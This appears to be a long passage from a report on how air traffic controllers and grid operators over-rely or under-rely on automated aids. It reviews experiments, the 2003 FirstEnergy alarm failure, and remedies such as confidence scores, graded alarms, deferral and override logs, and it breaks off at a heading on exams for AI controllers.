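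Automation can further delay the operator's takeover by hiding a fault. If a pump is slowly losing pressure, an automatic controller may compensate and keep the readings steady until it reaches its limit. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gradually.

Some decisions are too complex for a person to check fully. A grid operator can test one recommended set of switch positions in simulation, but cannot repeat a search through a million alternatives to see whether the software missed a better one. Bainbridge thought that in such cases people can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

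### Controllers with imperfect conflict detectors

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict-detection aid with experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of a proposed system where pilots and controllers would share responsibility for decisions. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

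Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers with a reliable aid detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. It was marginally worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms. A false alarm at least points to two aircraft that the controller can check, whereas a miss gives no prompt.

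Controllers in that experiment also felt more confident about working without automation when the aid was imperfect than when it was reliable. They had noticed that the aid was flawed, but their performance still fell.

In an experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), the psychologist Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. Those with more automation were less able to detect impending collisions when it failed.

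### The lumberjack effect

More automation improves results while it works, but makes them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch that covered 18 experiments. DOA, or degree of automation, increases when a machine does more of a task, or when it moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action.

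The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| **Performance while the automation worked** | 0.51 |
| **Performance after it failed** | −0.34 |
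| **Reported workload** | −0.24 |
| **Situation awareness** | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently each measure changed, not how much it changed. Only nine experiments measured performance after a failure, and in five of them performance got worse with more automation. The meta-analysis counted only statistically significant differences, and it scored Metzger and Parasuraman's study as showing no effect. Their result for a single conflict is therefore weak evidence on its own.

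The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped to choose or carry out an action. More automation went with better routine performance (correlation 0.68) and worse performance after a failure (−0.90), though not all six measured the effect of a failure. If the pattern holds in control rooms, replacing an alert with an advisory could reduce operators' ability to take over after a failure more than improving the alert would, because operators who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation first.

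Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, as they were in a recent partial replication. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided which pairs were in conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

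Students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 500 knots each come 3.4 nautical miles closer, which is most of the required separation of 5 nautical miles. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The students with less automation raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely.

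This experiment had no group working without automation, so it cannot show whether either kind of automation made students perform worse. The software also failed about once every 15 minutes, which is too often to reproduce the complacency that might develop over months of trouble-free use.

Students were more likely to catch a conflict the software had missed when they trusted the software more than they usually did. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, rising trust had slowed participants' responses. A simple account of complacency does not fit these results. Greater trust may sometimes mean that people have learned what a tool can and cannot do.

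Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found a contrary result with professionals. Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator at different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

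Wickens and colleagues, who had developed the lumberjack model, replied that the experiment had not properly tested it. The model predicts what happens when the software itself fails or gives wrong guidance. The "failure" in the experiment was a valve that did not close. The software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and software that helps people manage faults should help when a valve sticks.

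They also objected that the awareness measure required operators to identify which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved when more was automated.

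The first objection is the strongest. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that trained crews can stay aware of a plant while automation is working, but it provides little evidence of how they would cope if the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, and that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to them.

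### When a lighter workload helps

Automation could also make operators better at catching failures, because it leaves them more time and attention. *Augmented Visual Feedback* reports an experiment in which novices looked for aircraft conflicts with or without a display that showed where they were. The display cut average workload from 4.56 to 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 10 and helped the novices detect conflicts faster and more accurately. They still missed 6.6 percent of conflicts with the display, even though it was always right. They had only ten seconds to respond, and some may not have believed the display.

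That experiment measured the benefit of a working aid, so the novices never had to detect a failure. Griffiths and colleagues provide more direct evidence that workload affects the detection of failures. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 80 percent would resolve about 70 percent after a one-point rise. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect.

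An aid that substantially reduced workload might therefore help operators catch its mistakes. But the higher degree of automation in that experiment did not significantly reduce workload, and students who used it still responded more slowly.

Operators may also turn the attention they save to something else. In eight experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, participants had a second task. More automation improved performance on that task in three of the experiments and made no difference in the other five. A planner who uses the spare time to coordinate with a neighbouring sector may be using it well, but is not checking the conflict detector.

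Some aids add to the operator's work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made every decision and then had to check the computer's answer. Controllers who compare each advisory with their own plan have the same extra work.

### Isolated misses and complete breakdowns

A system can become safer even if its human backup gets weaker. Suppose one conflict detector misses 10 conflicts in 1,000 and the controller catches eight of them, leaving two undetected. A better detector misses one in 1,000. Even if its controller has become too inattentive to catch that miss, only one conflict goes undetected. Rejecting the better detector to keep the controller alert would be a mistake.

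The comparison changes if the detectors can stop working altogether. In the table, the controller with the better detector catches only 20 percent of the conflicts that the detector misses, and both detectors stop working without warning during a period with 50 further conflicts.

| | Ordinary detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts missed by the working detector, per 1,000** | 10 | 1 |
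| **Share that the controller catches unaided** | 80% | 20% |
| **Undetected while the detector works** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Undetected during the breakdown** | 10 | 40 |
| **Total undetected** | 12 | 40.8 |

With these figures, the better detector leaves more conflicts undetected if more than two conflicts occur during a breakdown for every 1,000 that the detector handles while working. The result depends on the controller not knowing about the breakdown. A controller who knew would watch the traffic more closely, and managers could reduce the number of aircraft entering the sector.

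### The alarm that failed in August 2003

Before the blackout of 14 August 2003, the alarm system at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed without the operators noticing. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, an investigation report, the software that processed alarms got stuck in an endless loop at 14:14, and FirstEnergy had no routine check that would have revealed this. Two servers then failed. At 14:54 the computer support staff knew that the functions on one server had stopped, but not that the alarms had failed 40 minutes earlier. They did not tell the control-room operators about the server failure, and did not fully test the critical functions after restoring the system.

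The operators therefore saw a quiet screen and had no warning that it might be wrong. The grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, according to BTW Media's account of the official task force's final report. Anyone who noticed the alarm failure promptly would have had about 50 minutes to arrange other ways of watching the lines.

A long period without alarms can be evidence of a fault. Suppose a control room normally receives ten alarms an hour, at random times. The chance of receiving none for 40 minutes is then about one in 800, so a failed alarm system may be a more likely explanation than a quiet grid. People are bad at noticing that something has not happened, but a separate program could send a test alarm every few minutes and warn the operators if it failed to appear. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" in 1983.

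Warnings also reached FirstEnergy from outside. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reports that coordinators at the Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator, which monitored the regional grid, had at least three conversations with the company as the problems grew. In the hour before the blackout, according to telephone transcripts reported by the Associated Press (2003), a regional engineer asked why FirstEnergy had not responded to a line outage reported some time earlier. A FirstEnergy technician replied, "We have no clue. Our computer is giving us fits, too." He added that they did not know the status of parts of the surrounding system.

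Telephone reports of outages deserved particular weight because the callers used different equipment, which was unlikely to make the same errors as FirstEnergy's alarms. Staff did not respond to the earlier report, which is consistent with their trusting their own screens more than an outside warning. The technician's later reply shows that he knew by then that the computer was unreliable, but this did not tell him which lines were out. He was in the position Bainbridge described, trying to work out the state of a system that had already begun to fail.

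Over-reliance on a reliable alarm explains only part of what happened. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, one cause was that FirstEnergy lacked procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. Without such procedures, even attentive operators could have missed the failure.

FirstEnergy disputed the emphasis on its control room. According to the Los Angeles Times, its president, Anthony Alexander, said that events on one utility's system could not explain the outage, and the company pointed to growing demands on the grid. Those demands may help explain why the outage spread so far, but they do not refute the task force's finding that informed operators could have acted to contain the initial problem. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task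 Force's *Interim Report*.

### Skills that fade without use

An operator who notices a failure in time may still lack the skill to deal with it. Bainbridge reports that experienced plant operators could move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, whereas beginners overshot and had to make repeated corrections. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may take over with the skill of a beginner. Operators are also likely to have to take over when the plant is behaving unusually and controlling it takes more skill than normal.

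Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people develop this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. This gave them practice they would otherwise have lost, though managers might have called it disuse of the automation.

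The first people to monitor an automated system usually learned to do the job by hand. Bainbridge worried that such systems depended on skills that later generations would never acquire. A tool could therefore perform well in trials with experienced controllers and become riskier 20 years later, even if the software had not changed.

The simulator experiments on air traffic control cannot measure this loss of skill. The students in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues learned the task and faced the failures within a few hours, so their slower responses more likely reflected poor awareness than forgotten skills. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test the same operators without the tool before and after months or years of using it, and compare them with others who had kept working by hand. The difference between poor awareness and lost skill matters because a clear warning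 that a tool has failed would help an inattentive controller, but not one who no longer knows how to separate the aircraft without it.

The risk is different for load forecasters, whose models' daily errors regularly remind them to check. But a forecaster who only approves the model's figure gets no practice at making an independent estimate, and may need to make one when a storm like Elliott brings conditions unlike any in the model's training data.

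## Interfaces, procedures and training that calibrate reliance

Designers, managers and trainers can try to prevent over-reliance and under-reliance by changing what operators see, when they see it or who makes the final decision. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on students, online participants and doctors, not on grid operators or controllers. The time available also limits which remedies are practical, because a procedure that improves tomorrow's load forecast may be useless to a controller who has 20 seconds to prevent a collision.

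### Independent answers combined by a rule

Operators usually see the machine's advice and then decide whether to follow it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a procedure that removes this decision. A person and a machine answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer is accepted. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

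When there are only two possible answers, this rule overturns the machine's answer only if both people independently reject it. Suppose each person is right 85 percent of the time, the machine is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent. The rule gives the right answer when the first person and the machine are both right, or when one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees:

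0.85 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.952

The resulting accuracy of 95.2 percent is higher than that of either the person or the machine alone. The first person and the machine disagree in 22 percent of cases, so 1,000 cases take 1,220 human judgements. A majority vote among three such people would be right 93.9 percent of the time and take 2,255 judgements for the same 1,000 cases, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

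With people of this skill, the rule beats the machine only if the machine is less than 97 percent accurate. Shared errors lower that limit. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, including one from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In all six, it beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone.

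*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of the rule with ordinary advice. It uses people's unaided answers in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, to calculate the decisions the rule would have produced. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than people who saw the machine's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

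The reason lies in the cases where the first person and the machine disagreed. Applying the average rates that Berger and colleagues report to 1,000 cases gives these numbers of correct final answers:

| | Machine right (210 cases) | Machine wrong (130 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person sees the advice and decides** | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| **Second person breaks the tie** | 149 | 61 | 210 |
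| **Always follow the machine** | 210 | 0 | 210 |

People who saw advice that contradicted them mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The tiebreaker, a second person who had not already given an answer, sided with the machine more often. By these averages, though, always following the machine would have worked just as well as using a tiebreaker, and would not have required a second person.

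The rule also lets through more of the machine's mistakes. Compared with ordinary advice, it produces 78 more correct answers when the machine is right and 43 fewer when the machine is wrong. Ordinary advice is therefore the better procedure if an uncorrected machine error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong override, as a missed conflict between aircraft easily does.

The rule's main drawback is that it needs a second person to break ties, which was necessary in between 22 and 49 percent of cases in the ten datasets. An organisation can make the most of its best people by giving them this role, since they then see only the disputed cases. The rule suits decisions made over hours, such as whether tomorrow's congestion justifies acting today. A controller and a planner might use it in a few minutes, but not in seconds. A load forecast is a number, so a weighted average serves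 the same purpose without a tiebreaker. Nobody in these studies worked under the rule, so its effect on effort and attention is unknown.

### Confidence scores that separate right from wrong advice

Operators can use a machine's confidence scores, unlike its average accuracy, to judge which of its answers to doubt, but only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 1, they separate them perfectly.

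Well-calibrated scores can still have no sensitivity. Suppose two machines are each right in 90 of 100 cases, and an operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of case.

| | Machine A | Machine B, when confident | Machine B, when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| **Confidence shown** | 90% | 97.5% | 60% |
| **Machine right** | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| **Operator alone right** | 80 | 64 | 16 |

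Both machines' scores match their accuracy. Machine A gives every answer the same score, so the operator can do no better than follow it every time and get 90 right. With machine B, the operator can follow the 80 confident answers and decide the other 20 alone, getting 94 right in total. The sensitivity of the scores is 0.5 for A and 0.83 for B.

The gain depends on the operator being good at the cases that are hard for machine B. An operator who got only ten of those 20 right would finish with 88 right, and would do better to ignore the scores and follow the machine.

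Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 online participants, who watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and confidence score and could change their own answer. Each participant worked with one of five AIs.

| AI accuracy | Sensitivity of its scores | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
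| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate AI helped people as much as the best of the others, because its scores showed them when to ignore it.

These participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the scores meant. Controllers seldom get such feedback. Even when the scores were nearly perfect, participants did not use them fully. Those with the AI that was 66 percent accurate could have reached about 84 percent by following its confident answers and using their own judgement for the rest, assuming they were as accurate as usual on the cases it got wrong.

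A score takes little time to read, so most of the work falls to the developers. They can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores, but improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training. Numerical scores suit decisions with minutes or hours to spare. When operators have only seconds to decide, designers have to turn the score into something simpler, such as the colour of an alarm.

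### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the machine's should keep the machine's answer from influencing theirs. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest test of this order, a randomised trial with 70 doctors. One group consulted a customised GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other group first wrote down a diagnosis and plan using ordinary references, then received the AI's assessment and a summary of where it agreed with and differed from their own.

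The AI-first group scored 85 percent and the judgement-first group 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The judgement-first doctors had averaged 75 percent before they saw the AI's assessment. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment.

In the trial, the judgement-first doctors pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers had affected its analysis. To keep the two judgements independent, designers have to hide the person's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the person.

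Earlier results are no more encouraging. *Who Goes First?* (2022) cites one study in which recording a prediction before seeing the AI's advice brought marginal gains, and another that found no difference whether the prediction or the advice came first. Procedures that push people to think longer about a case improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but took more time.

The gains are probably small partly because people stick to an answer once they have chosen it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) examined urgent medical decisions, including whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. Of the participants who chose a wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation, 51 kept their answer and 15 switched to the right one. A recorded judgement is therefore more useful when a formula or another person, rather than its author, combines it with the machine's answer.

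In Everett's trial, the judgement-first doctors took about a minute longer per case, on top of roughly ten and a half minutes. A load forecaster has time for that. A controller who has to make a plan before seeing an advisory loses most of the time the advisory would have saved, so the procedure suits light traffic or training but not decisions made in seconds.

### Explanations and second answers

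Explanations are meant to help operators check advice instead of guessing whether to trust it, but the evidence that they help is mixed. MAHALO found no significant overall benefit to controllers from greater transparency. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with advice alone.

Some explanations make people rely on bad advice. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. This may be because written reasoning can make a wrong answer sound plausible, whereas highlighting mainly directs people to material they can judge for themselves. The experiment did not test this explanation.

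A machine can also show its second choice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed online participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent.

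Nearly all of the clear benefit came from questions the model had answered correctly, where participants improved by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to over-reliance. But on the questions the model got wrong, the display neither raised nor lowered people's accuracy on average. Much of the gain on the other questions came from people adopting the model's answers, which an organisation could have used without asking anyone.

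Explanations take time to read, so they suit planning better than live control, and nobody has time to read one in the last seconds before a collision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe saving some of that time by having the machine explain alternatives only when its confidence is low. For controllers, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes showing each aircraft's planned path and the points where it will receive instructions, with the reasons available on request. Its developers have built prototypes but have not yet tested them with controllers.

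### Help with parts of a task

A machine can split a problem into parts and pass the operator only those in which its confidence is low, instead of offering a complete answer. Xu and colleagues tested this on the same difficult questions. GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine parts, answered them and handed over those in which its confidence was below 80 percent. It then combined all the answers into one.

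People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on three sets of questions about detecting deception. There, the model had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and had not included a question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The individual figures are very uncertain because the 122 questions were spread over eight sources, but that failure would matter in any field, since people can answer every part correctly and still get the whole wrong if the machine leaves out an important part.

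A grid company could have experts choose in advance which parts of a forecast to estimate separately. For a load forecast, one person might estimate the effect of a factory closure and another the effect of a holiday. Before Winter Storm Elliott, a fixed list of parts would have helped only if someone had thought to ask whether the holiday or the late cold explained the low demand.

The method mainly requires the experts' time and regular reviews of the list. It suits decisions made over hours, but a controller with only minutes to decide could still answer one narrow question, such as whether a climbing aircraft has clearance to stop at a lower level.

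### Graded alarms

A graded alarm uses different colours or sounds to show how likely danger is, giving operators a confidence score they can take in at a glance. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested graded alarms with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. They had five seconds to respond to each alert and could not inspect the container.

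All three alarm systems were equally good at detecting faults and gave 68 alerts. They differed only in how they divided them.

| System | Alert | Share that were real | Students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One level** | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| **Two levels** | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| **Three levels** | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

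When alerts had a single level, students ignored nearly half of them but could not tell which ones to ignore. When alerts were graded, students responded to every red alert and skipped most of the yellow ones. They made fewer wrong decisions because they repaired fewer good containers, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty ones.

Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students ignored the yellow level almost completely, so they may have treated the three-level system as a simple alarm with a higher threshold. If so, designers could get the same benefit by sounding fewer alerts.

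A study closer to aviation found no overall benefit from adding a middle level of alert. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for conflicts on a traffic display while keeping a cursor on target, a task that stood in for flying. In the first of two experiments, with 12 pilots, the middle level sped up responses when the flying task was easy but slowed them when it was hard, which is when an operator most needs a clear alarm.

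Neither experiment tested controllers, for whom real conflicts are far rarer. If one encounter in 1,000 is a conflict, a top-level alert must be about 1,000 times as likely to sound for a conflict as for a harmless encounter before half of those alerts are real. *Evaluations of conflict probe alert reliability requirements* (2016), an FAA experiment with eight controllers, was meant to vary the likelihood settings that determine which potential conflicts trigger alerts, but technical problems prevented this.

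Graded alarms are one of the few remedies here that can work within seconds. They could provide the severity-based alerts that the NTSB recommended, but controllers might come to ignore the lower levels. Designers also have to do extra work to set the thresholds, and operators have to learn what each level means.

### Machines that hand uncertain cases to people

A machine that can tell when it is likely to be wrong could decide the easy cases itself and pass the rest to a person. This is called deferral, and whether it improves accuracy depends on how the two compare on the cases passed on:

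gain = cases handed over × (person's accuracy on them − machine's accuracy on them)

Handing machine B's 20 unsure cases to people gains 20 × (0.80 − 0.60), or four correct answers. But cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. On the 122 questions in which GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7 percent of the time and unaided people 28.4 percent. Handing all of these questions to people would have lost about 11 correct answers.

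Xu and colleagues also tried more selective rules that compared the person's confidence with the machine's. Across all 952 test questions, the best rule raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a gain of about four questions that could easily be chance. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence scores were a poor guide to which questions these were. The participants were members of the public, so experts might have gained more.

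Deferral may also change how people treat the advice they receive. According to research cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to discount even superior advice. The paper examines whether people who consider themselves experts accept more of an AI's advice if the AI sometimes declines to give any. Greater acceptance would help only if it applied mainly to correct advice.

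A person who receives a difficult case may need to pass it on to someone else, and seeing the machine's answer can discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. When a machine hands over a case because its confidence is low, the interface should therefore probably hide the machine's answer at first.

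Letting people choose when to ask for help can also cause problems, because they may misjudge when to use it. UC Irvine's *Beyond Accuracy*, a page of talk abstracts, describes an experiment in which people were not very good at judging when to use an AI helper, although the researchers had deliberately made the helper annoying.

The main drawback of deferral is an uneven workload. A conflict tool might hand over one case in 50 on a normal day and half of them during a thunderstorm, when the controller is already busy. People who decide few cases also lose practice. Deferral suits decisions made over hours, and those made in minutes if the machine hands the case over early. A controller who has not been following the situation cannot safely take over with seconds left.

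### Training that includes machine failures

Training can show operators failures they would rarely meet at work. If a controller's tool gives a faulty advisory about once in 50 shifts, a simulator session with five faulty advisories contains as many as the controller would see in about 250 shifts. Trainers can include missed conflicts, plausible but unsafe advisories and complete breakdowns, so that controllers have to notice each fault and handle the traffic without the tool.

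The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Before the main alarm experiment, the students in the simulated plant practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after every wrong decision. The researchers then told them what share of each kind of alert was real. Li and Steyvers's participants also learned from feedback. Practice may explain why both groups used the machine's signals sensibly, but neither study had a comparison group without practice.

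Borst, Visser and colleagues argue in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices* that training will be critical for helping controllers understand the reasoning behind automation and keep their own expertise. Understanding why a tool fails should help more than memorising examples of its failures. A controller who knows that a tool projects aircraft in a straight line can expect it to be wrong when one is about to turn.

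Failure training could also cause under-reliance, since people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. If a tenth of the advisories in a simulator are faulty, controllers may expect the same at work. Trainers should tell them how often real advisories are faulty and test how they respond to both sound and faulty advice. Managers would need to pool results from many controllers to judge whether the training works, because one controller's score is too imprecise. Rejecting eight of ten faulty advisories, for example, is compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

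Training requires simulator time, instructors and shifts away from the control room. It can help with decisions at any speed, but it matters most for those made in seconds, when operators can use only what they have already learned.

### Logs that compare overrides with outcomes

To learn when to override a machine, operators need a record of whether their past overrides worked. A useful log includes the machine's original advice, the operator's own judgement, the final decision, the reason for any change and the outcome. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts how often people followed and overrode advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A log should likewise cover both followed and overridden advice, because over-reliance means following wrong advice, and a record of overrides alone would miss those cases.

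The operator's first judgement matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, agreement with the machine does not prove reliance on it.

Suppose a grid company reviews 80 changes to its load forecasts.

| Reason recorded | Changes | Average effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific news that the model lacked** | 20 | 250 MW smaller |
| **The figure looked wrong** | 60 | 30 MW larger |
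| **All changes** | 80 | 40 MW smaller |

The breakdown shows that forecasters would do better to stop making the 60 changes that had no specific reason, even though the overall average suggests that they should continue as before.

The best evidence from professionals is the study by Fildes and colleagues of more than 60,000 supply-chain forecasts, which found that small human adjustments often made the forecasts worse. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a similar comparison every year. Such records can show where people improve on a machine, but neither was a test of whether forecasters get better when they are shown their own results.

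Controllers seldom learn whether an advisory was right. To score them, reviewers could replay the traffic in a simulator, first with the advisory and then with the controller's plan, though the simulator may make the same mistakes as the tool.

Logs take staff time and can discourage justified overrides if managers use them to assign blame. Managers should judge patterns over many cases, since a sensible decision can still turn out badly. Software can record even fast decisions, and operators can add their reasons afterwards.

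### A day-ahead load forecast

A load forecaster has hours to decide and learns the result the next day, so most of these remedies could work together. Suppose the model predicts a peak of 120,000 megawatts for tomorrow, and the software saves that figure before anyone can change it.

Before looking at the model's forecast, two forecasters separately list anything they know that the model does not and estimate the effect. Both list a factory closure, which one expects to cut demand by 600 megawatts and the other by 500. The company averages estimates that differ by less than 200 megawatts and sends larger differences to a third person, who calls the factory. Software subtracts the average, 550 megawatts, from the model's forecast of 120,000 and publishes 119,450. The forecasters make no other changes unless they can name a reason.

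The model also flags that tomorrow's temperature is outside the range of its training data, so the planner leaves the forecast alone and increases the reserve, using a probabilistic forecast if one is available. The next day, actual demand is 119,300 megawatts. The model's forecast is logged as 700 megawatts too high and the published forecast as 150 too high, with the difference attributed to the closure.

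| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Save the model's forecast and score both** | Professional hurricane forecasters do this. Extrapolated to load forecasting |
| **Change the forecast only for specific news** | Supported by records from professional planners and an online experiment. Extrapolated to load forecasting |
| **Estimate the effects separately and combine them by rule** | Extrapolated from reanalysed data on other tasks |
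| **Increase the reserve when the model flags unfamiliar weather** | Extrapolated from calculation |

PJM or another grid company could test the whole procedure cheaply. For a few months, staff could use it to produce a second, unpublished forecast and compare its errors with those of the model and the official forecast.

### An en-route conflict advisory

An air traffic controller has less time than a grid forecaster and needs a procedure that gets simpler as the deadline approaches. Suppose a tool predicts at 10:00 that two aircraft will lose the required separation at 10:08, and that one must start turning by 10:04 to prevent it.

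The tool marks the pair of aircraft in amber or red, depending on how likely the conflict is. The advisory appears at once in heavy traffic, but in light traffic it appears only after the controller has entered a plan. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues used a simplified traffic simulation to study when and how a system should offer controllers such extra support (*Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, 2022).

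The display shows one solution, with the path the aircraft would take and how close it would come to the other aircraft. The controller can ask for the reasons. If the controller prefers a different plan, a trial-planning tool projects both plans. An FAA report on conflict resolution advisories describes one such tool, which US en-route controllers already used. If both plans keep the aircraft apart, the controller can use either, and if only one does, the controller uses that one.

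This check fails if the trial-planning tool and the adviser make the same mistake, such as projecting that a climbing aircraft will stop at the wrong level. So the controller or planner also compares the cleared levels with the pilots' readbacks. If they find an error, they discard both projections and separate the aircraft by their usual methods.

At 10:03 the comparison ends, and the controller issues the plan that passed the checks. If neither plan passed, the controller separates the aircraft as if the tool had failed, a situation that training should already have covered. If a conflict alert sounds later, the controller sets the tool's advisory aside and issues a safety alert if the aircraft are unsafely close. If TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory, they follow it, whatever the controller has said.

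| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Grade the warning by likelihood** | Extrapolated from students and student pilots, with mixed results |
| **Make a plan first in light traffic** | Extrapolated from doctors, for whom it brought no clear advantage |
| **Show one solution, with reasons on request** | Controllers in trials said they preferred this. Its effect on errors is untested |
| **Project an alternative plan before using it** | Controllers have used such tools at work. Using them to settle disagreements with an adviser is extrapolated |
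| **Stop comparing at a fixed time** | Extrapolated from the time an instruction needs to work |
| **Practise with faulty advisories** | Extrapolated from feedback in laboratory tasks |
| **Follow TCAS resolution advisories** | An established rule for professional pilots |

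## Testing, live use and rules on who decides

A procedure for checking machine advice works only if the machine has been tested beforehand and someone has the authority to reject its advice. British researchers have tested AI agents on part of the training course for air traffic controllers. In the United States, the FAA has deployed an AI planning tool nationwide, and lawmakers want to know how the agency tested it.

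### An exam for AI controllers

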